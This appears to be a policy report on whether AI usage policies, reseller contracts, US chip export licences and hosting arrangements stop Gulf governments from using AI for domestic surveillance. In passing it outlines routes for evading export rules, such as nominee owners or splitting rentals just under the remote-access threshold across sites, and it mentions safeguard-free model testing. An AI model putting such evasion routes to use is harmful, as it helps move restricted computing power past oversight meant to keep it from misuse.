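Several of these rules depend on local law, so they offer little protection where repression is legal. Microsoft bans "unlawful" surveillance, for example, but that ban does not apply to a state whose laws authorise the police to read everybody's messages. Another clause in the same code covers some of this surveillance, because it requires a person's consent for ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking, whatever the law allows. Microsoft has acted against surveillance by a state customer at least once, in the case of the Israeli military.

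Microsoft's rule on inferring sensitive information about people is more carefully worded. Officials may do this without consent only if they act lawfully and answer to judges "in a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary". A government cannot meet that condition by decree. But to enforce it, Microsoft would have to tell a paying government that its courts are not independent, and the code does not list the countries that qualify.

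OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance has gaps that a legislature could use. Suppose a state makes it a crime to insult the ruler and orders its interior ministry to scan social media for offenders. OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but the law has authorised this monitoring and can add nominal constraints. The company also rules out retaliation against people for "the lawful exercise of rights", but insulting the ruler is no longer lawful. If a prosecutor reviews each case, the ministry can say a human exercised judgement.

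OpenAI would still have grounds to refuse. It excludes "gross violations of human rights" even where national law permits them, although it is unclear whether prosecutions for insult would count as gross. It also leaves decisions about intrusions on privacy to governments only if they are accountable to their publics and act within a democratic rule of law, which rules out autocracies.

The same principles, however, allow for partners that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", a description that fits the UAE about as well as any country. Strategic alignment may count in such a partner's favour but should not be decisive by itself, and OpenAI says it will also consider human rights, oversight and the specific risks. OpenAI is judging a customer when it weighs these factors, and nobody outside the company can check how it does so.

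OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in June that it prohibits uses that facilitate illegal activity, such as mass domestic surveillance, torture and war crimes. That prohibition does not cover surveillance that is legal in the country doing it, unless OpenAI means illegal under international law.

SpaceXSI's policy can favour a government that censors, because it bars users from trying to generate or distribute content that is "illegal or prohibited under the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction". Read literally, a Saudi citizen who asks Grok to draft criticism that Saudi law prohibits breaks the contract, but a ministry that uses Grok to find such criticism breaks no specific clause, except perhaps the one on infringing people's privacy, which an accommodating national law could also satisfy.

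Lawful-use wording has drawn objections in the United States too. Under OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", which include the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance statutes. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that the government has its own reading of what "consistent with applicable laws" allows. American critics can at least argue about those laws in court. A foreign ministry's version of the clause would presumably cite its own country's statutes, and the protection for "U.S. persons" would not help an Emirati.

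Deferring to the law works better when the law is narrow. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements* explains that the EU's AI Act lets police use live biometric identification in public places only where it is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. OpenAI's own policy is stricter, banning the practice unless the company grants an exception.

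### How a rule reaches a ministry

Governments often buy AI through a cloud company or a firm they own, so the supplier's rules have to reach them through another company's contract. Anthropic tries to bind everyone directly with a usage policy that covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as people who use products built on Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow "Customer and its Users" to use the services only in compliance with that policy.

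SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, updated on 27 October, require the customer to hold its end users to enforceable terms "no less protective of SpaceXSI and the Services" than the company's own. SpaceXSI has no contract with the end user. If a user breaks the rules, SpaceXSI can block particular requests, suspend the customer, or ask the customer to suspend the user. If these terms applied to Humain, which is backed by the Saudi state, it would have to impose SpaceXSI's rules on Saudi ministries and cut off any ministry that broke them. Humain's actual agreement may well differ, but its terms do not appear to be public.

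The phrase "protective of SpaceXSI" is a weak point because a reseller could argue that it must pass on the rules that protect the company, such as those against hacking the service, but has more freedom with the rules that protect other people. SpaceXSI would probably disagree, since it also requires the customer to comply with the whole policy. The contract limits its benefits almost entirely to the parties and SpaceXSI's affiliates, so the people with the strongest reason to challenge the reseller's reading, such as a dissident whom a ministry had tracked with Grok, could not sue for breach. The customer and SpaceXSI can sue each other in Wichita County, Texas.

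The same terms make it harder for SpaceXSI to notice such tracking. Customers may send personal data only through a "zero data retention" service, where SpaceXSI deletes each exchange within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety. This rule is sensible for a hospital, but a ministry that followed it while building files on named people would leave SpaceXSI no record of what it was doing.

A developer's rule can also stop applying when an intermediary has its own licence for the model. In 2023 OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, but the Pentagon had access to them through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which was not subject to the same policies. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* attributes this account to several OpenAI employees. Nobody needed to break a contract, because Microsoft had a licence to use the technology and sold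 the service to the Pentagon under its own terms.

OpenAI's November 2026 policy partly closes this gap. A business now needs OpenAI's prior review and approval to let third parties reach its models directly, but not just for building the models into an application. Inception42, the Emirati company that will bring OpenAI's models to government, would therefore need this approval if it gives ministries direct access to the models, but not just for supplying finished products. The ordinary rules and the national security approval still apply to a finished product, which could be a surveillance tool, but OpenAI has to learn what the product does before it can apply them.

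If the customer holds the weights, the developer's usage policy may not apply at all. Humain and the American chip company Groq host two of OpenAI's open-weight models in Saudi Arabia, where public institutions can use them without sending data abroad, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain, Groq deploy OpenAI’s new models in Saudi Arabia*. OpenAI's usage policy governs the use of "OpenAI services", and a model that Humain runs on Groq's hardware does not appear to be one. Humain could also retrain the models to refuse fewer requests, as Microsoft's researchers did with the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, though nothing suggests that it has.

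### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

Microsoft's deal with G42, the Emirati technology group, is the fullest known attempt to turn general rules into specific duties for a state-linked company. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and the companies backed it with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 must also ask Microsoft's permission before it shares the technology with other governments or with militaries. Both terms appear in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

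Because the ban mentions chips, it goes further than a usage policy can. OpenAI's rules apply only to OpenAI's services, so they would not prevent a company from downloading someone else's face-recognition model and running it on its own machines. If the G42 ban works as CSIS describes it, G42 may not run any company's face-recognition model on the chips the deal covers.

The UAE's history shows why such a ban is needed. According to a Wired feature cited by CSIS, the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a firm it controlled, carried out years of covert hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. G42 promised not to conduct surveillance, but its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so his official duties give him a reason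 to want it.

The known checks mostly address Washington's fear that chips or models would leak to Beijing. US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated data centres for security breaches that China could exploit. Documents that G42 showed to CSIS list more than 100 security and privacy controls that the company adopted voluntarily, along with know-your-customer checks (establishing who is renting the computing capacity), with particular attention to customers who train frontier models. G42 has also removed Chinese hardware that it says was worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. None of these measures would obviously catch an Emirati agency with valid credentials using the service to watch people in the UAE.

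CSIS toured a data centre and interviewed senior executives at both companies, partly with the UAE embassy's help, and found nothing to contradict the claim that security met normal American commercial standards. It also said that many of the controls looked like standard practice, and that it could not judge how well they worked without much more technical detail. A G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors, which, if true, would mean the duties are more than nominal.

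Even these visitors describe the surveillance ban and the permission rule as reported terms. The text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how the parties define surveillance, who checks for it, whether the Emirati government accepted duties of its own, or what Microsoft may do after a breach. There is also no public record of whether G42 has asked to share the technology with another government, or how Microsoft responded.

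### Whether any foreign government has a less restricted model

A relaxed-policy version is a model or access tier that refuses fewer requests than the public one. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a supplier giving one to a foreign government for surveillance, policing or offensive operations. Semafor reported on a UAE version of ChatGPT that would have carried extra restrictions, and gave no indication that OpenAI planned to loosen the model's other refusals.

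Suppliers have published exceptions to their contracts, which change what a customer may do but need not change the model. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced the company's first exceptions in 2024, for selected agencies doing legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. By December 2025, its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* listed an agency's legal powers and the degree of independent and democratic oversight among the criteria, and kept the bans on censorship, domestic surveillance, weapons design and malicious cyber operations. It named no countries. An earlier notice, *Updating our Usage Policy*, had expanded the number of countries whose police could use Anthropic's products for a few approved tasks, such as call-centre support and summarising documents. This is the clearest published case of a supplier making special terms for foreign police.

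The best-documented argument over exceptions concerns the American military. Anthropic refused to add mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons to its contracts with the Department of War, and said the contracts had never included the surveillance. President Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, and OpenAI took the contract, as The Intercept (2026) reported. The public knows what each side wanted because both talked to the press. A similar disagreement between a supplier and a Gulf ministry would probably stay private, since neither side would gain from making it public.

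Foreign agencies get special access for cyber defence. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists "Trusted Access for Cyber" partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, all set up within about a month. The list includes no Gulf state. The company had also expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, a model it offers for public health and biodefence work, to selected American and allied partners.

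OpenAI does not say in that post whether these agencies' models refuse less. They probably do, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding it to exploit it, and a programme for trusted defenders would achieve little if the model refused their requests. Anthropic says its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, gives successful applicants "adjusted safeguards", but it does not say whether any foreign agency has joined. An agency that can use a model to find flaws in its own networks can also use it to look for flaws in other people's, and only the contract and whatever monitoring the supplier does would stop it.

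Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had run one of its cyber tests on Claude Mythos 5 that July with safeguards switched off. This is the closest case on record to a foreign government using a frontier model without its usual protections. But the institute was measuring what the model would do, whereas a ministry would use it in its daily work. The test shows that suppliers can provide such access when they choose to.

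The public may learn little about most exceptions that OpenAI grants in future. The published policy does not include OpenAI's written terms with individual partners. OpenAI says its decisions on national security customers will build up "case law", which it promises to share with "the company", within legal and security limits, but does not commit to publishing.

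## What the US chip licences require

The US government can attach conditions to the American chips even where a supplier's usage policy may not apply, as with the open-weight models that Humain hosts. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and issues the licences. Its published conditions are almost entirely about keeping computing power away from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

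### How an exporter gets a licence

The company that ships the chips usually applies for the licence, rather than the government that wants them. US control continues after delivery. Sending the chips on from Saudi Arabia to another country counts as a "reexport", and passing them to a new user inside the kingdom counts as an "in-country transfer". Either may need its own licence.

The exporter first works out how powerful the chip is. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. This is well inside the controlled range. The exporter then looks at the destination, the recipient and the intended use, any of which can make a licence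 necessary. For example, an H200 needs a licence to go to Saudi Arabia but not to Germany.

BIS normally sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend an answer. Committees of officials settle disagreements. Reviewers follow a published policy for each kind of case. A "presumption of denial" means they will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.

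The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published the full conditions of any Gulf licence. The best guide to what it can ask for is its rule on chip sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule allows case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips if the exporter certifies a long list of facts. The buyer must have know-your-customer procedures strict enough to keep out unauthorised remote users. The application must describe those procedures and the site's physical security, and list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment, and sales to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant facts "using any methods it deems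 appropriate".

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. It can revoke the licence and bar the offender from American exports.

Prosecutors can use these penalties against an exporter or a broker, but a foreign ministry has much less to fear from an American court than from losing its next delivery of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to recognise this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its interim rule in force since 19 November, warns of consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system.

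In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply these items to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. But data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

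### Chips, remote access and weights

Export law treats shipping a chip, renting it to someone over the internet and copying a model's weights abroad as separate acts. Until November 2026, only shipping a chip needed a licence in practice.

BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014 (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to Shanghai required a licence.

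The November rule closes part of this gap by regulating chips according to who will use them, though renting access to them still does not count as an export. An exporter now needs a licence for any data centre, wherever it is, that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share their workload as a single system count as one.

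The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold years after the chips arrived. Its owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

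The threshold leaves some room for evasion. As the law firm describes the rule, an operator with several unconnected sites could apparently rent 700 H200s to Chinese customers at each. That would work poorly for training a frontier model, which requires many chips working closely together, but well enough for running one.

Export law now restricts weights the least. The Biden administration created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with the most computing power. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule deletes it. General bans on dealing with sanctioned countries, blacklisted firms and weapons programmes still apply, and the government can issue an order about a particular company's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Otherwise, a supplier such as OpenAI can decide for itself whether to put a copy of its best model in Abu Dhabi.

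### The diffusion rule and what followed it

The weights category belonged to the AI diffusion rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while China would have remained cut off. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, would each have been capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, roughly 50,000 H200s, with separate arrangements for trusted American cloud companies.

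The rule emphasised paperwork before shipment. According to a summary on JD Supra, one of its licence exceptions required a certification to reach BIS before any shipment of more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s.

BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would write a replacement. No single replacement followed, and on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports. In the meantime BIS enforced the chip controls only for certain groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and for companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country. The November rule formally repealed the diffusion rule.

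It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean company would need one for the same data centre. This makes sovereign AI harder to achieve if that means a country owning the machines, and it gives a government in a hurry a reason to choose an American operator.

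Congress has considered two bills that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would bring remote access under export-control law. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the 2018 act for its November rule. The rule's roundabout design suggests that BIS still has no direct power over remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to build a way of verifying a chip's location into the product. Both bills will lapse and need reintroducing if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027. They cover who gets computing power, but not what a government does to its own citizens with it.

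### What Washington has promised the Gulf and what it has licensed

Reports about Gulf chip deals often mix up ceilings, promises and licences. All the figures below are maximums.

| Recipient | Chips | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| UAE as a whole | 500,000 a year | Ceiling in press reports of May 2025 |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed in September 2025, by Microsoft's account |
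| G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Approved in November 2025; licence-free since July 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
| QAI, Qatar | 100,000 through 2028 | Promised in November 2026 |
| US operators in Qatar | 200,000 through 2028 | Promised in November 2026 |

The newest agreement is with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, values it at tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the official US term for AI under an executive order.) Commerce "has agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access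 and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis".

The announcement does not say that BIS has issued any licences yet, and it does not define an "advanced chip". A chip that Nvidia sells in 2028 will probably do several times the work of one from 2025, so a limit on the number of chips only loosely limits computing power. The G42 and Humain approvals avoided this problem by counting in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip.

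The announcement also doesn't specify who will use the 200,000 chips in American-run data centres. An American operator would control the machines and answer to American law, which helps prevent diversion, but it could rent the chips to other American companies, customers in Asia or Qatari ministries.

Qatar's allowance averages just over 140,000 chips a year. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The UAE's reported ceiling is more than three times Qatar's rate. According to press reports in 2025, G42 would get a fifth of the UAE's chips and American companies the rest, so the Qatari state company has a larger share of a much smaller total.

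The licences announced for the UAE cover far fewer than 500,000 chips a year. CSIS reported that Washington approved Nvidia H100s for a Microsoft-operated facility in late 2024. Microsoft later said that licences it received in September 2025 covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. The A100 dates from 2020, so it would take far fewer GB300s to provide the same computing power. Other American operators may hold undisclosed licences.

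In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the state-linked companies G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with both companies about those requirements. That could mean anything from BIS explaining the conditions to BIS still negotiating them after the approval was announced.

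### Licence-free chips for the UAE

Unlike its neighbours, the UAE now has a list of approved recipients for which BIS has dropped the chip licence requirement, as of 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list covers all UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). BIS also says it intends to look favourably on applications for MGX, the Emirati investment company.

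State-owned corporations and government contractors are not on the list of buyers exempt from the licence requirement. A state-owned hospital company would therefore have to apply for a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, while the Emirati armed forces can buy them without one.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS says the two companies will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define that phrase. Moving the headquarters to Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require American owners. The difference matters a lot for G42, because its chair is the UAE's national security adviser.

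The rule sets no limit on how many chips approved recipients can buy. If the reported ceiling of 500,000 a year still exists, it is in the agreement between the two governments, whose full terms do not appear to be public. The rule also attaches no KYC, physical security or reporting conditions to the exemption. Chips that G42 bought under its 2025 licence presumably remain subject to that licence, and the governments may have privately agreed on other duties. But the UAE, the most favoured Gulf state, now has fewer published conditions than Qatar.

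BIS states that approval leaves in place a separate part of the regulations, which restricts particular uses and users. The November rule on remote access belongs to that part, so G42 would still need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold.

Adding a new company to the list involves less scrutiny than granting a normal licence. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally review export licences. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said that licences for companies like G42 had been contentious because the companies might serve Chinese customers, and that the new arrangement leaves no room for debate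 within the administration.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain presumably still needs a licence for each further purchase. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington extends similar terms to other partners.

### What the conditions would catch

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wants 10,000 chips and sets up a company in Dubai to rent them from a Gulf data centre. All three conditions that Commerce named for Qatar are relevant. Physical security stops anyone from carrying the chips to China. Controls on remote access should prevent a customer from sharing its login. A KYC check should reveal that the Dubai company has a Chinese parent, and the November rule then requires a licence.

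The KYC check is the weakest of these because it depends on the operator finding out who really owns a customer. BIS expects operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership. US export law also treats awareness of a "high probability" that something is true as knowledge of it, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to ask. A patient buyer could still hide behind a nominee owner or buy through several small customers. CSIS observed after visiting the UAE that computing power can be diverted remotely even while the hardware stays secure.

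Suppose a Gulf interior ministry rents 5,000 chips from the national AI company and uses them to match faces from street cameras against a list of activists. This would not breach the published conditions, because the chips stay in their racks, the ministry's staff log in with valid credentials, a KYC check confirms the ministry's identity, and its government is not under an American arms embargo.

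None of the terms Commerce has announced for Qatar, Humain or G42 covers use of the chips against the recipient country's own population, and neither does the UAE rule. BIS's explanation of the November rule lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and "weaponized disinformation", and presents them all as threats to American security or foreign policy.

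The unpublished terms could be broader. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that export conditions could secure commitments to responsible AI development and deployment as well as to cybersecurity. The nearest known example is the reported ban on surveillance in Microsoft's agreement with G42, which extends to AI chips. But that is a promise from one company to another, and it is unclear whether the ban would apply to the chips G42 can now buy without going through Microsoft.

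### Human rights in licence review

Under the 2018 act, export controls should serve American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". BIS has applied this most directly to "crime control" goods, such as fingerprint equipment and restraints for police. It generally approves these exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to abuse human rights.

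In October 2020 BIS extended that test to most other licensed goods, if the recipient could use them "specifically" to violate or abuse human rights. This wording suits AI chips poorly, because the same chip can translate school textbooks and sort intercepted messages, so an exporter can nearly always describe a harmless use. A reviewer who knew that the buyer was a surveillance agency could still object. BIS acted on such grounds in 2019, when it blacklisted Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese technology companies over their role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

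The test applies only when a licence is required. If an Emirati security agency can buy chips without one, the purchase gets no individual review in which an official could ask what the chips are for. The July rule also made UAE government agencies eligible for a licence exception that covers some goods controlled for crime-control reasons, subject to the exception's limits. The rule therefore reduces individual review for part of the category in which human rights have counted most.

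BIS justifies the UAE's new status by citing its military cooperation against Iran, its system of trade controls, its role as a commercial hub and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The rule does not mention human rights. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to any of the multilateral export-control regimes. The other members include NATO countries and other American allies.

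Exports to Qatar and Saudi Arabia still need licences, so human rights could be a factor in those reviews, though there is no public sign of whether they have been. The Commerce Department's Qatar announcement covers trade surpluses and American manufacturing, but not Qatar's treatment of its residents.

### Whether the conditions are enforceable

The US government has a reasonable case on diversion. Most of Qatar's chips will go to American operators, which have much to lose if they break American law. The Qatari and Emirati arrangements also give Washington leverage over time, because Qatar will receive its chips over about two years and G42's approval is due to expire in April. BIS says it has export control staff in the UAE and works with the authorities there to watch for smuggling networks. An inspector could also detect the theft of thousands of chips from a data centre, because it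 would leave empty racks.

Remote use leaves the chips in place, so to detect it an inspector would need customer records, usage logs and enough technical knowledge to tell one large computing job from another. Commerce has not said whether BIS can demand the records and logs from QAI or Humain, how often it inspects, or what it has found. The requirements may be "rigorous", as Commerce says, but outsiders cannot check.

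Past experience gives some reason for doubt. Johnson describes reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have reached China. If these unproven allegations are right, a single customer got a very large number of chips past a system that depends on sellers knowing their buyers. In the UAE, G42 told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that the national security adviser oversees.

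Senator Elizabeth Warren objects to the people involved as well as the security risk. After the July rule, she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in World Liberty Financial, President Trump's family cryptocurrency company. Her statement does not show that the investment influenced the rule, but it gives outsiders a reason to want evidence of compliance from someone other than the administration and the companies.

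The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must expand its AI partnerships overseas to keep its lead over China. It also raises the idea of publicising the G42 and Humain requirements as part of a clear roadmap for further exports. Publication would help other buyers prepare, and it would show whether the conditions address domestic surveillance.

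The 2018 act requires BIS to keep licence applications and related information confidential, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies can fairly ask to keep their prices and the layout of their security systems secret. The case for secrecy seems weaker for a condition forbidding a government to use the chips for mass surveillance, if one exists.

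## Who runs the machines and who can see the use

Chip licences and usage policies both rely on someone noticing when a government breaks the rules, and the companies running the machines are best placed to notice. Several companies may share that job. One owns the building and controls its doors, power and network cables. Another administers the servers and can normally read whatever is in their memory, including the model's weights. Whoever runs the model receives each prompt in readable form. If another company built the application that officials type into, that company can also record which official sent each prompt.

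### Four ways to host a model

The comparison below assumes ordinary servers without special encryption. Most of it is inferred from how hosting works, because the contracts that would settle the details are secret.

| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who can apply filters | Who can update the model | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run service with local data storage | The supplier's systems, and its staff if it keeps logs | Supplier and customer | Supplier | Supplier |
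| US operator in a foreign-owned building | The supplier's systems, and perhaps the operator's administrators | Supplier and customer | Supplier | Supplier, the operator's administrators, perhaps an intruder |
| Sovereign cloud run by a local firm | The local firm | Local firm and customer | The supplier issues updates, the local firm installs them | The local firm's administrators |
| Weights held by the customer | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer already has them |

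Putting the servers in a foreign-owned building changes little about who sees the prompts, as long as the supplier still runs the model. It mainly exposes the weights to people who can get into the building. Having a local firm run the model changes more, because the supplier may then know only what that firm tells it. Updates also get slower. A supplier can patch its own service the same day it discovers a new jailbreak, but a local firm has to receive, test and install the fix.

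### Local storage and local inference

Britain has a supplier-run service with local storage. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would get ChatGPT Enterprise, and that customers could store their data in the UK from 24 October 2025. The ministry was the first to use this option, which covers only storage. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the UK as a region without local processing, where the company may process and temporarily store content elsewhere. A civil servant's question about a prisoner may therefore be processed in another country before the saved copy is stored in Britain.

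OpenAI had a separate plan for more sensitive work, Stargate UK, which would have run its models on British machines for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". OpenAI paused the project in April 2026.

The UAE already has inference residency, OpenAI's term for running a model's computing on chips inside the country, and Britain is still waiting for it. A later update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) says the service began in the United States and Europe in January 2026. The UAE followed, becoming the first country in the Middle East and North Africa to have it, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. No other region has it yet.

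An Emirati organisation that wants local inference has to use an older model. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for the UAE, although OpenAI now sells GPT-6 models elsewhere. Developers who build their own services can also use GPT-5.2 there. OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction. It may lack chips in the UAE, or it may be reluctant to send the weights of its best models abroad, which its security paper would allow for.

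Local inference also covers only part of the processing. OpenAI promises to keep the heavy computing on a customer's content in the country, but other steps may happen abroad, such as checking a login, routing a request or extracting the text from an uploaded PDF. If an official uploads a scanned contract to ChatGPT, a server outside the UAE might extract its text before the model in the UAE processes it.

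### The Abu Dhabi agreements

The four agreements Abu Dhabi signed on 2 November 2026 mostly follow this pattern, in which OpenAI runs the model on machines in the UAE. Gulf News carried the fullest public account, a report from the Emirati state news agency, as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The report is promotional, but it describes who does what.

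The permit pilot is part of a project called Machine-Readable Government, in which the model checks each application against the government's rules and an official decides. If an importer applies to bring in honey, for example, the model might find that a laboratory certificate has expired and cite the relevant regulation. The official would then decide whether to hold the shipment or ask for a new certificate.

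The citation is an advantage because an importer who disagrees could argue about a specific rule. The promise that officials keep the final decision is harder to assess. An official with two hundred applications may approve whatever the model recommends, and there appear to be no public figures on how often officials overrule it.

Gulf News reports that the pilot uses OpenAI's UAE inference residency, so OpenAI still runs the model and can change it. The machines are presumably not Stargate UAE's, because its first buildings were not yet operating when the pilot began. Neither side has named the data centre.

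ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed an agreement with OpenAI and Inception42 to use GPT models across its operations, with inference in the UAE. The models will help with operational, investment and commercial decisions. Inception42 is also involved in OpenAI's work with the sovereign investor Mubadala.

Under the five-year agreement, Inception42 will help supply OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, combining them with its own AI products and consultancy. An application built by Inception42 could record every prompt and answer, add instructions, and filter the answers. Inception42 belongs to G42, whose chair is the UAE's national security adviser, so G42 might see the questions that a teacher or hospital administrator types into such an application. No public evidence suggests that Inception42 keeps or shares such records, but the terms on logging don't appear to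 be public.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE will eventually put far more of this computing in one American-run cluster. The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the cluster's planned size as 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to The Decoder, G42 pays for the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The other partners are Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

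The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus, are nearly ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold them. Engineers will next commission the site, which means testing the power, cooling and equipment before use. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE.

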